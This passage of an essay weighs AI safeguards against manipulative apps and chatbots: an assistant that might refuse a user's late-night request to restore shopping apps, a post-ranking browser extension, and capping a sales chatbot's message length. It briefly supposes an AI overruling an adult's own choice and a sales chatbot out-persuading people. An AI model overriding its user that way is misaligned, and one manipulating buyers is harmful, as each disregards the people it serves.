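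The assistant would also have to decide which of her desires to protect. If she asks it at midnight to bring back the shopping apps, it is useless if it obeys, but if it refuses, a machine is overruling an adult. The phone limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment avoided this problem because people set their own limits in advance.

A simpler safeguard might not need to know anyone's weaknesses. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues tested moved hostile posts down on X without X's cooperation, and it assessed the posts rather than the reader. Limiting the AI to human speed and length removed its lead over the coached debaters, so a similar tool might protect people by shortening a sales chatbot's messages and letting through one claim at a time. Nobody has tested this. The tool would also need access to the conversation, which the owners of phone apps can refuse, so even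 this safeguard may depend on a law requiring them to allow it.
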